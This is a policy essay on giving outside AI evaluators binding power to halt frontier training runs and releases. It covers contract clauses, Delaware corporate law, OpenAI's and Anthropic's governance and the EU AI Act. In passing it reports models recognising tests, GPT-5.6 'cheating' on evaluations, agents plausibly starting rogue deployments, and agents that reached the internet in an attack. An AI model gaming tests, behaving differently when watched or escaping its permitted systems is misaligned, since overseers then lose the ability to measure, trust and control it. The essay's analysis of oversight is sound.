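The main difficulty is that models can recognise tests. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when models believe somebody is watching. In May, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness Apollo had seen. According to Forkast, Apollo also found signs of test awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length.

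Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The lower figure isn't necessarily better news, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have detected tests less often or may have detected them just as often without writing it down.

Suppose test awareness halved the quick test's detection rate in the invented example, from 80 to 40 percent. The reviewer would then miss 12 of the 20 dangers, and only 14 percent of her alarms would be right. Like the limits on Apollo's access at OpenAI, test awareness weakens a clean result much more than a bad one, so it matters most when a reviewer must decide whether to lift an order. UK AISI thought the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models have merely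 become better at evading monitors, because that requires deep access to the company's systems.

Some evaluators give no answer. In February, Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That would have blocked the release if Apollo's approval had been required, but not if Apollo had only held the power to stop it. The choice between these two arrangements matters more when evaluators are often unsure.

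Working conditions make the tests worse than they have to be. Testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that companies had cut some testing periods from weeks to days, and that several testers often share one connection to a model and soon reach its usage limit. A developer could improve both conditions within a week.

In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI wants reports to specify which claim a test was designed to check and to share the evidence that the result is valid. That seems a sensible minimum for any finding meant to stop work. A reviewer who extends a stop could reasonably have to do both, but there may not be time before a three-day hold.

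### The argument for binding power

The case for giving somebody outside the company power to stop its work has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers gain from speed, so they will sometimes continue when they ought to stop.
2. Some of the harm can occur before a model's release.
3. Publishing a warning comes too late to prevent that harm.
4. Somebody outside the company must therefore be able to stop the work.

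Developers have a financial incentive to move quickly. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and says that he isn't speaking for OpenAI, explained in *What Should Be Done* (Ball, 2026) that companies recover a significant part of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. Every week of delay therefore costs them money. Ball was arguing against delaying releases, but his point also explains why a company might decide a doubtful case in its own favour. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, its chief scientist Jared Kaplan told Transformer, in *The end of voluntary pauses*, that the original policy had consisted of unilateral commitments. Developers do sometimes stop despite the incentive to continue, and OpenAI halted its own work several times in 2026.

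The claim about harm before release has the strongest evidence. METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025, eighteen months before the July attack. It later studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote after the attack that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects a capable misaligned model to do its damage during training or internal testing, and Apollo wants outsiders to assess training runs as they happen.

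Publication is slow, and a developer can sometimes prevent it. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that it changed no conclusions for them, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on non-public information.

An evaluator can warn the company privately within minutes, which weakens this premise. Publication would be too late only if the developer heard the warning and carried on. There is little public evidence about how often that happens. OpenAI patched the security holes that METR and Redwood Research found, and there is no well-known case of a developer refusing to halt when an evaluator urged it to. Such refusals may have stayed private, or evaluators may avoid asking because they depend on the company to invite them back.

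The conclusion is also stronger than some of its supporters need. Even if the premises are true, the outsider with the power to stop work could be a regulator or a court, acting on the evaluator's evidence.

Reviewers may stop work by mistake. In the invented example, three out of four first alarms were false. A short hold limits the damage from each mistake. Developers make mistakes too, as OpenAI's staff did when they let the tests continue on 27 June. Stopping too early mostly costs the developer money, whereas a developer that stops too late may harm people who never agreed to the risk. But frequent false stops would do some lasting damage, because engineers may take later ones less seriously.

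Developers might also respond by showing reviewers less, perhaps by leaving an awkward training run off the agreed list. Relations between OpenAI's staff and outsiders are already tense. In the autumn the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, even though the evaluators could only write reports.

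A legal right of access would largely answer this worry, especially if refusing access could itself trigger a stop. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be. Without such a mandate, there is a good argument against demanding stop-work authority in the next voluntary agreement, because the evaluator could lose the access it has now. Access might remain a problem even with a mandate, since Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, expects tighter security at AI companies to make outside access harder.

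### Who pays the reviewer

A reviewer who depends on a developer for money or access has a reason not to stop the developer's work. METR, which has been unusually open about this, disclosed that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced its *Frontier Risk Report*. It let companies leave the exercise silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He largely blamed this for the short testing time and limited access as well.

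Evaluators have tried several ways of limiting the problem:

- Besides taking no fees from AI companies, METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR lists foundations, philanthropic funds and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters, and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.
- AVERI, an institute for AI auditing founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives. It accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).
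- Anthropic pays directly for Faculty's work, which it considers urgent. In the same announcement, which CNBC quotes, it said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

An auditor may have a larger conflict of interest than its payment for the review. Accenture owns Faculty. NPR reports that another part of Accenture works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and that neither company's press release mentioned this as a possible conflict. If Faculty could halt Anthropic's next release, it could delay a product that its parent company wanted to sell.

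Personal ties are harder to remove. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers.

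A common fund would weaken the link between reviewers' findings and their income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one with independent management, eligibility rules for assessors and a list of approved methods. If the fund also handled appointments, companies would contribute without choosing who reviewed them. For stop-work authority, control over appointments matters more than who pays the fee, because a company that could replace its reviewers could do so after their first stop order.

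A philanthropist who fears AI might prefer to fund reviewers who stop work readily, and a developer appealing a stop would be entitled to ask about that.

### Whether there are enough qualified people

CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands. Kevin Werbach, who leads an AI accountability research group at the University of Pennsylvania, considers the whole field "not robust enough right now". If evaluators had to staff a first test, an independent second test and an appeal for every disputed stop, they would soon run out of people.

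Funding for AI evaluators is growing quickly. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly five times its contributions for all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about thirty in 2026. Some of the new money will be spent on tests. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a sufficiently hard test of hacking ability would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

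Experienced people will be harder to hire than software flaws are to buy. Their scarcity is a reason to begin, for now, with a few triggers that take little expertise to check, such as refused access or disabled monitoring. A small team could enforce these triggers at several companies, even though it could not reliably judge imminent danger at all of them.

### Less careful rivals

If only one developer accepted stop orders, it might lose ground to its competitors. This would be unfair, and could be dangerous if a less careful company took the lead. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by the think-tank researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets five conditions for any intervention, one of which is that it should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries.

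The loss depends on how long the stops last. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. At those rates, a one-week hold sets a developer back by about 3 to 5 percent of a doubling. That is tolerable once, but much less so if it happens every month. A 30-day stop sets the developer back by up to a fifth of a doubling.

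A law that covered every large developer in a country would keep careful companies from losing ground to domestic rivals, but it would not bind companies in China. Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead partly to gain time for managing risks, and a country with a lead of several months can take some one-week holds and stay ahead. They also suggest a less disruptive response than a halt. If automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer. They are unsure whether deliberately pacing AI development would do more good than harm.

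### Who should decide

Many people who disagree about the remedy agree that developers should not make the final decision. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, conceded that GPT-5.5 might be entirely safe, but argued in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that no frontier developer, including OpenAI, should be the one to decide. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set and oversee the thresholds, and point out that food and drug companies do not judge the safety of their own products alone.

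This does not mean that METR or Apollo should decide. Nobody elected them, and METR itself warned that the public should not treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR was also happy to test methods without what it called the additional friction of a formal oversight relationship. An evaluator with stop-work authority would have to accept that friction, including appeals, published reasons and rules about conflicts of interest.

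A government can give private reviewers a public mandate. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposes that governments license private organisations to verify whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its head, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their favour. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said he had told a congressional sponsor that the company supports a federal version of this idea. Supporting licensed verifiers does not imply agreeing that they may halt a training run. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes one role of outside assessors as extending a company's own expertise and resources, a much more limited role than halting a run.

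Others want a public body involved. After OpenAI limited the scope of the Hugging Face investigation, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer did the same after a crash. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) concluded that a regulator should be able to investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence. Those powers would also help a reviewer whose stop order relied on logs that the developer did not want to share.

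In his June essay, Ball warned about public bodies that can block models without clear rules. By then the administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. Ball called this licensing in all but name, and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. He argued that officials without a standard would keep refusing, and that access would shrink to a few organisations that were already powerful. Developers, he said, would also lose the experience of real use that helps them make models safer.

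Ball considered the security concerns serious and thought clear, predictable regulation would be far better than the existing arrangement. His criticism is therefore a strong objection to letting officials stop work whenever they feel uneasy, but a much weaker one to a three-day hold when a safeguard the developer promised is missing. He was also criticizing limits on releases, whereas halting one internal training run takes no existing product away from customers, and developers can find out whether their monitors work without millions of users.

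The best division of labour is probably close to the Swedish one. A reviewer inside the company could order a hold of a few days, mainly under agreed rules. After an independent second test, a public authority would decide whether to extend it. The reviewer is likely to notice the problem first, and the authority can answer to the public for a long and expensive halt. But the authority would need staff who could understand a frontier training run within about a week. Ball doubted that the American government had them. He wrote that officials had dismissed a new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within days of hiring him, and that the rest of its staff had reportedly spent much of the spring under a stop-work order.

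## Creating the power by contract or company charter

A developer and an evaluator could create stop-work authority by contract, without waiting for legislation. Customers in other industries have long reserved this kind of power in their purchase contracts.

### Two clauses already in use

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets the terms on which most US government agencies buy goods and services. Under FAR's *Stop-Work Order* (1989), the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency, may at any time and for any reason order the contractor in writing to stop all or part of the work. The contractor must obey immediately and take reasonable steps to keep its costs down. The officer must cancel the order or terminate the work within 90 days; otherwise, the order expires and the contractor goes back to work.

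Under FAR's *Suspension of Work, Stop-Work Orders, and Government Delay of Work*, the officer can extend the order only if the contractor agrees. Cancelling the order takes the same approvals as issuing it, so a junior official can't alone lift a stop that a senior official had to approve. If the stop delayed the contractor or raised its costs, the officer must adjust the schedule or the price. The contractor normally has 30 days after the stoppage ends to request an adjustment.

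Large construction projects often use standard contracts from the International Federation of Consulting Engineers (FIDIC, from its French name). In FIDIC's 1999 contract for building work, the engineer who administers the project may instruct the builder to suspend any part of it. The builder must protect the unfinished work, and gets extra time and its costs unless its own faulty work caused the suspension. After 84 days, the builder may ask to resume. If the engineer does not agree within 28 days of the request, the builder can treat the suspended part as cancelled, or end the contract if the suspension covers the whole project. The customer appoints and pays the engineer, so she is not neutral.

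In both cases a customer halts work that it ordered and pays for the halt, whereas an AI evaluator has not ordered any work. At the earlier example's hypothetical cost of $5 million a day, a 14-day halt would cost $70 million, almost everything METR raised in the six months before August. An evaluator's clause therefore has to make the developer bear its own losses from a halt, and the developer will reasonably want narrower triggers in return. Under the FAR clause, an agency that buys AI services could halt only the work its contract called for, not the training of the developer's next general model.

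Still, both clauses have features worth copying. The time limits force somebody to make a decision. Saving a checkpoint before halting a run is a good AI counterpart to the builder's duty to protect unfinished work.

### A clause for an AI evaluator

A stop clause for an embedded evaluator might read as follows in plain words. The time limits are suggestions, and a lawyer would have to define several terms.

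| Part of the power | Draft term |
|---|---|
| **Holder** | The lead evaluator at the developer, or her deputy if she is unavailable, may issue a written stop order without anyone else's consent. |
| **Activity covered** | The order may halt any training run, test, internal use or release of a model that can execute code or use a network. It must name the activity. The developer must stop the computation, after saving a checkpoint if that is safe. |
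| **Trigger** | (a) A safeguard listed in the schedule is missing or has stopped working; (b) the developer has withheld promised access for more than 24 hours; (c) a model has acted outside the systems it had permission to use; or (d) the work poses some other serious and imminent danger. |
| **Standard of proof** | For (a) to (c), the event has more likely than not occurred. For (d), the evaluator has reasonable grounds and puts them in writing. |
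| **Duration** | 72 hours. An evaluator from a different organisation may extend the order to 14 days if her own test supports it. Only the arbitrator may extend it further. |
| **Lifting condition** | The developer passes a test named in the order. If the evaluator does not respond to the results within 24 hours, the arbitrator decides. |
| **Appeal** | The developer may appeal to an arbitrator whom both sides chose when they signed. She decides within 48 hours, and the work stays stopped until then. |
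| **Sanction** | The developer consents in advance to a court order, pays a fixed sum for each day of disobedience, and lets the evaluator publish the order and her reasons. |

The clause applies to unreleased models, so it would have covered the research prototype behind most of the July attack. Trigger (c) had occurred well before 27 June, so an evaluator who knew that agents had reached the internet could have stopped the run. Before the restart in early July, a sensible condition for lifting the stop would have required OpenAI to show that agents could not get out by other routes.

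Trigger (d) will cause the most trouble, because a second evaluator may need weeks to assess an unfamiliar danger, and the order would lapse in the meantime. That drawback seems acceptable, since the power lets one person halt an expensive project on her own judgement.

A developer could most easily weaken the clause by listing very few safeguards in the schedule. An evaluator should probably refuse to sign unless the schedule includes monitoring of every tool that agents use and isolation from outside networks. She would also need protection from lawsuits over honest mistakes, as Swedish safety representatives have, because the developer's claim for a week of lost training could bankrupt her employer.

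### If the developer disobeys

If the developer ignored the evaluator's order, the evaluator could ask a court for an injunction, a binding order to stop. American courts usually award money for breach of contract. They order specific performance, which requires a party to do what it promised, only when money would be inadequate. Money would clearly be inadequate here, since the evaluator loses almost nothing when a training run continues.

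The same fact also creates a difficulty. Someone who asks for an injunction normally has to show that they will suffer irreparable harm, but the people most at risk from a runaway agent are not parties to the contract. The parties can state in advance that disobeying a stop-work order would cause irreparable harm. Delaware's courts often accept such statements, but they don't have to. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so, and a company that defies it risks fines for contempt of court. The judge will probably be more willing to issue the order if the evaluator can point to a missing safeguard than if it has only a strong suspicion.

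The contract could also set a sum that the developer owes for each day it disobeys a stop-work order. American courts enforce an agreed sum if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss, but not if it is so large that it amounts to a penalty. A developer could argue that, for example, $5 million a day is a penalty because the evaluator itself loses almost nothing.

English law may suit an evaluator better. Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, English courts have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in seeing the promise kept. In that case, the court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who overstayed in a free car park, even though this cost the operator nothing. An evaluator's interest in preventing a serious accident seems at least as legitimate, although no court has decided this.

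A legislature can also exempt particular contracts from the rule against penalties, as Delaware did for mergers in 2024. A company can now claim the premium its shareholders lose when a buyer backs out, if the merger agreement provides for it, according to the synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024). Delaware could exempt safety contracts too.

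The penalty has to be large to have any effect. If an extra week of training is worth $100 million to a developer, a penalty of $35 million will not stop it. The contract should also state that payment does not buy permission to continue. Without that term, the developer might have no real duty to stop, only a choice between stopping and paying. The money should go to a charity or a common fund, so that the evaluator doesn't profit from issuing orders.

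Developers may prefer arbitration to court because it keeps trade secrets private. The main arbitration institutions offer emergency arbitrators, but the process is too slow for a three-day hold. The International Chamber of Commerce normally appoints an arbitrator within two days, who then has up to 15 days to decide. The draft clause avoids this delay by naming an arbitrator at the start. Big construction projects often have a standing dispute board for the same reason, and its members can follow the work before a dispute arises. An arbitrator can't punish contempt, so the evaluator might still need a court to enforce the decision. But the judge would be enforcing a decision by somebody who understood the project, and wouldn't have to assess the training run herself.

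Publishing a report is the only one of these remedies that needs no judge or arbitrator. The developer would agree in advance that if it disobeyed an order, the evaluator could publish the order and the evidence, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The evaluator could also deposit a sealed copy with a law firm, which would send it to named regulators if the developer had not stopped within, say, six hours. The threat gives the directors a reason to find out quickly why their staff are ignoring an order the company promised to obey, though it can't force the company to stop.

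### Keeping the developer from ending the power

These remedies do little if the developer can cancel the contract on the day an order arrives. A fixed term with no early exit addresses outright cancellation. The contract could run for two years, for example, and keep any existing order binding after it ends. The developer could still refuse to renew, which would give the evaluator a reason to be less strict in the final months. A term that covers a whole training run, including the release, would help more than one that ends on an arbitrary date.

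The two parties could also cancel the power together, since an evaluator who wants to be invited back might agree to drop an inconvenient clause. To prevent this, the contract could give a third party, such as another evaluator or a charity, its own right to enforce the clause. Under a 1999 English law, once the third party has told the party bound by it that it accepts the clause, the contracting parties normally can't remove the right without the third party's consent. American states recognise similar rights, but the rules vary, so the contract should expressly forbid any change without that consent.

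Other companies could make the developer's compliance a condition of doing business with it:

- A cloud provider could refuse to run a model while a stop order against it was in force. This would be the most direct device, because the provider controls the computers. But Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, so these providers would lose money by enforcing the condition. Google and Meta also train on their own machines.
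- An insurer could exclude damage caused by work that continued after a stop order, much as marine insurers rely on warranty surveyors. A developer that expected to lose its cover would have to weigh the whole cost of an accident.
- A lender could treat disobedience as a default and demand its money back. For a company that borrows billions to build data centres, this is a very serious threat, perhaps so serious that no lender would carry it out over a three-day hold. A higher interest rate would be more believable.
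- A large customer could suspend payments or refuse to buy a model that the developer had released in defiance of an order. This is good protection against an unsafe release but does little about internal use.

Each of these companies could waive its own condition, so the evaluator should ask at least one of them for a direct promise. The developer then could not negotiate that condition away without her knowledge.

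### Whether a Delaware board may give the power away

OpenAI and Anthropic both run their businesses through Delaware public benefit corporations, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a company's board manages its business or directs the people who do. Exceptions must come from the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation, the charter it files with the state. A developer or one of its shareholders might argue that a contract letting an outsider halt the developer's most important work unlawfully takes control of the business away from the board.

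Companies often limit their boards' freedom by contract. A bank loan, for example, may forbid a borrower to sell a factory without the bank's consent. But a contract can restrict a board so heavily that the board no longer runs the company. In a dispute over Moelis & Company, an investment bank, the courts had to consider when a contract reaches that point.

Moelis & Co had agreed to get approval from its founder and largest shareholder, Ken Moelis, before taking certain corporate actions. A pension fund shareholder sued nearly ten years later. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes, held that several provisions of the agreement violated section 141(a), according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024). The court considered that the approval rights together restricted the company's internal governance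 and belonged in its certificate of incorporation.

Delaware's legislature reacted within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, allows a company to make contracts with its current or prospective shareholders that restrict what it may do or require someone's approval before it acts. The company doesn't have to amend its certificate of incorporation to make such a contract, but the contract can't contradict the certificate.

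The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision on 20 January 2026. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, attribute the result to laches, a rule against suing after an unreasonable delay. Laches can save a voidable act, which is one a court may set aside, but not an act that is void from the start. According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, the court asked whether the company had any lawful way to achieve the same thing. The company could have put the approval rights in its certificate, so they were at most voidable.

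The court did not decide whether the agreement was valid, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that it also avoided the substance of section 122(18). In a later case about approval rights, *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner*, the Delaware Supreme Court restated that such provisions would be voidable even if a challenge succeeded. The lower court is still working out what follows from this. LexBlog's *Chancery's deep doctrinal dive* (2026) describes a June decision on the difference between void and voidable acts.

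If a shareholder waited years to challenge a stop clause that a developer had signed, a court might well reject the challenge as too late. This helps an evaluator only a little, because a shareholder who sued in the first month would not face that obstacle, and the court would have to decide whether the clause was valid.

Section 122(18) doesn't cover a contract with an evaluator that owns no shares. According to the legislature's synopsis, companies can still use their general power in section 122(13) to make contracts with other parties, including contracts with the same kinds of restriction. But section 122(13) lacks the words that protect a shareholder contract from section 141(a). A narrow clause would probably be upheld, because a three-day hold on one training run looks more like a lender's condition than a transfer of management. A clause that let an evaluator halt any model for any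 reason and any length of time would be much easier to challenge in court.

An evaluator could buy one share to try to qualify under section 122(18), which requires her to sign in her capacity as a shareholder. A court might doubt that she had done so, and she would also own a small stake in the company she was reviewing.

It would be simpler for an existing shareholder to sign the contract and name the evaluator as the body whose consent the company needs. Section 122(18) allows approval by "one or more persons or bodies" and does not appear to limit these to shareholders and directors. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, could sign such a contract because it holds shares. No court has yet ruled on such an arrangement.

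A company could also write the power into its certificate, which would give the evaluator the firmest protection. Section 141(a) expressly allows a certificate to give some of the board's powers to other people. Both the board and the shareholders would normally have to vote to repeal the provision, which a company could not easily arrange during a three-day hold. However, an outsider who exercises a board's powers may also take on a director's legal duties to the company and its investors.

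The board can't achieve the same thing by appointing an outsider to a committee that exercises the board's powers, because section 141(c) requires every committee member to be a director. But section 141(e) does give directors an incentive to listen to evaluators, because it protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. Directors who halted a run on a competent evaluator's advice would therefore have a good defence if an investor sued them over the delay.

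### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI already has a committee, made up of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, that can halt its releases. The committee's present powers come from an agreement that OpenAI made in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. They agreed not to object to OpenAI reorganising its business as a public benefit corporation, and in return OpenAI made commitments on safety.

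Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee can therefore act on its judgement without having to show that OpenAI broke a rule. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same commitment.

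It is less clear whether the committee can halt training. Its oversight covers "model development and deployment", and the memorandum requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Read broadly, this wording would cover a dangerous training run. But the memorandum presents halting a release as the most severe measure, so OpenAI could argue that the committee's power goes no further. The contract would probably settle the matter. OpenAI had to give it to California's attorney general but had not published it by September 2026.

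The memorandum is also harder to escape than a developer's typical promise. Neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court has jurisdiction over disputes. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. If OpenAI released a model that the committee had halted, the attorney general would have a strong case for suing the company. (His November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the L.A. Times.) An evaluator is not a party to the memorandum and has no obvious right to enforce it.

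The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that it had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. He said other releases slipped because the committee asked for more data, and he recalled no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), by a group that opposed the reorganisation, quotes this testimony but points out that outsiders don't know when or why the committee acted. The lack of resistance is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen if the company strongly disagreed.

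The committee is only partly independent. Kolter does not sit on the business's board, though he may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. In September every other director of the nonprofit also sat on the business's board. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year from the reorganisation to name a second director who serves only the nonprofit, and Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not done so after ten months. The group also found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Two recently appointed directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

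When safety is at issue, directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not investors' profits. This duty is unusually strong, but part-time directors without staff may still depend on management to tell them that something is wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the alert on 27 June.

OpenAI's four outside evaluators can now speak to the committee directly, which partly addresses the problem. OpenAI could go further, without giving outsiders any new legal power, by requiring the committee to meet within 24 hours of an evaluator's request for a stop and requiring the work to pause until the committee had met. The committee would use the evaluator's information to decide whether to stop the work, but its authority over training would have to be made explicit first.

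### Anthropic's trust and outside reviewers

Anthropic gave an outside body influence over its directors rather than over individual releases. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first five, and the trustees elect their successors. The directors they have appointed include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

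The trustees are more independent of the company than OpenAI's committee, whose members are directors, but they can't order anyone to halt a training run. If the board refused to stop dangerous work, the trustees could try to change its membership, but the run might finish before the new directors first met. The trustees' independence is also limited, because Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers without their consent if a large enough majority agrees.

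The trust could be more useful in creating the power to stop work than in using it. Because it holds shares, it could perhaps sign a contract under section 122(18) that names an evaluator whose consent Anthropic would need. Directors the trust elected might also be more willing to approve a stop clause.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main public commitment on severe risks, took effect in February 2026. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and must submit them to outside experts for review in certain circumstances. The experts should have no major conflicts of interest, see a report with few or no redactions, and publish their assessment. Anthropic said at the time that its existing models did not yet require such a review, though it was already running pilots.

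Anthropic's policy lets reviewers criticise the company's decision to proceed and explain their criticism publicly, but it gives them no power to reverse the decision. Anthropic can also revise the policy, as it did when it dropped its earlier promise to pause. A contract that let reviewers impose even a 72-hour hold would bind the company more firmly than the policy does.

### Meta's Oversight Board

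Meta has gone further than either company in letting outsiders overrule it, but on a much less costly matter. Since 2020 its Oversight Board, a group of lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians, has reviewed decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must comply with a ruling on a particular post within seven days unless doing so could break the law. The board also recommends changes to Meta's general rules. Meta can refuse these but must respond publicly within 60 days, which is a form of comply or explain.

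In 2023 the board issued 53 decisions and overturned Meta in roughly nine cases out of ten. In many of these cases Meta had already admitted its mistake once the board picked the case, so the rate overstates how defiant the company was. In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had consistently followed its decisions on posts and had implemented 75 percent of its more than 300 recommendations, which is a good record given that the recommendations were only advice.

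In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, which Meta was not required to do. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

The Oversight Board's funding is more secure than that of most AI evaluators. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, which began with $130 million, so it can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. Members can't lose their seats over how they decided a case. But Meta picked the first co-chairs, who helped it choose the other early members, and the board will eventually need more money from Meta.

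An AI evaluator would benefit from the same kind of funding, but the board's record is little evidence of whether a developer would obey a stop order, because restoring or removing a post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas halting a training run might cost millions of dollars a day. The board's binding power also does not extend to Meta's larger decisions. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful posts and ended its American fact-checking programme. The board could not block either change, and in April it criticised Meta for acting hastily.

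## What AI laws let auditors and governments require

Unlike a contract or charter, a statute can create stop-work authority without the developer's agreement. But by early December 2026, no AI law in the European Union or the United States let a private reviewer halt a frontier model's training, internal use or release. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, but a developer that does badly in one won't have to stop work. Several proposals in Congress would create stop orders, but government officials or judges would decide whether to issue them.

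This section compares the laws on four points: whether a developer must hire an outside auditor, whether it must pass the audit, who can order it to make changes, and what it pays if it refuses.

### The European Union's route to a withdrawal

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, with additional duties for developers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". These developers must evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office and has had full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

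A withdrawal could begin with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give facts and reasons, but it does not bind the developer or the Commission. To get documents from the developer, the panel has to go through the Commission, which may request them if the panel's request is "duly substantiated", according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024).

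The Commission can then evaluate the model under Article 92. It may appoint independent experts to do this, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. The developer couldn't decline to renew these experts' access, as it can with METR and Apollo Research. But the experts must be independent of every AI provider, so Apollo, which OpenAI pays, might not qualify.

According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that does not comply, so a request to withdraw a model is effectively a stop order.

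The Commission may require a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It may ask for a withdrawal, the most drastic measure, whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". This is the vaguest of the conditions, and the article does not expressly require an evaluation first. EU courts require official measures to be proportionate, so they would probably expect good evidence before upholding a withdrawal.

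Under Article 93, the AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting a measure. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Such a commitment would have been harder for Anthropic to drop than its promise to pause.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum is $600 million. A halt costing $5 million a day, as in the earlier example, would take 120 days to cost that much, so a developer would usually lose less by obeying than by paying the fine.

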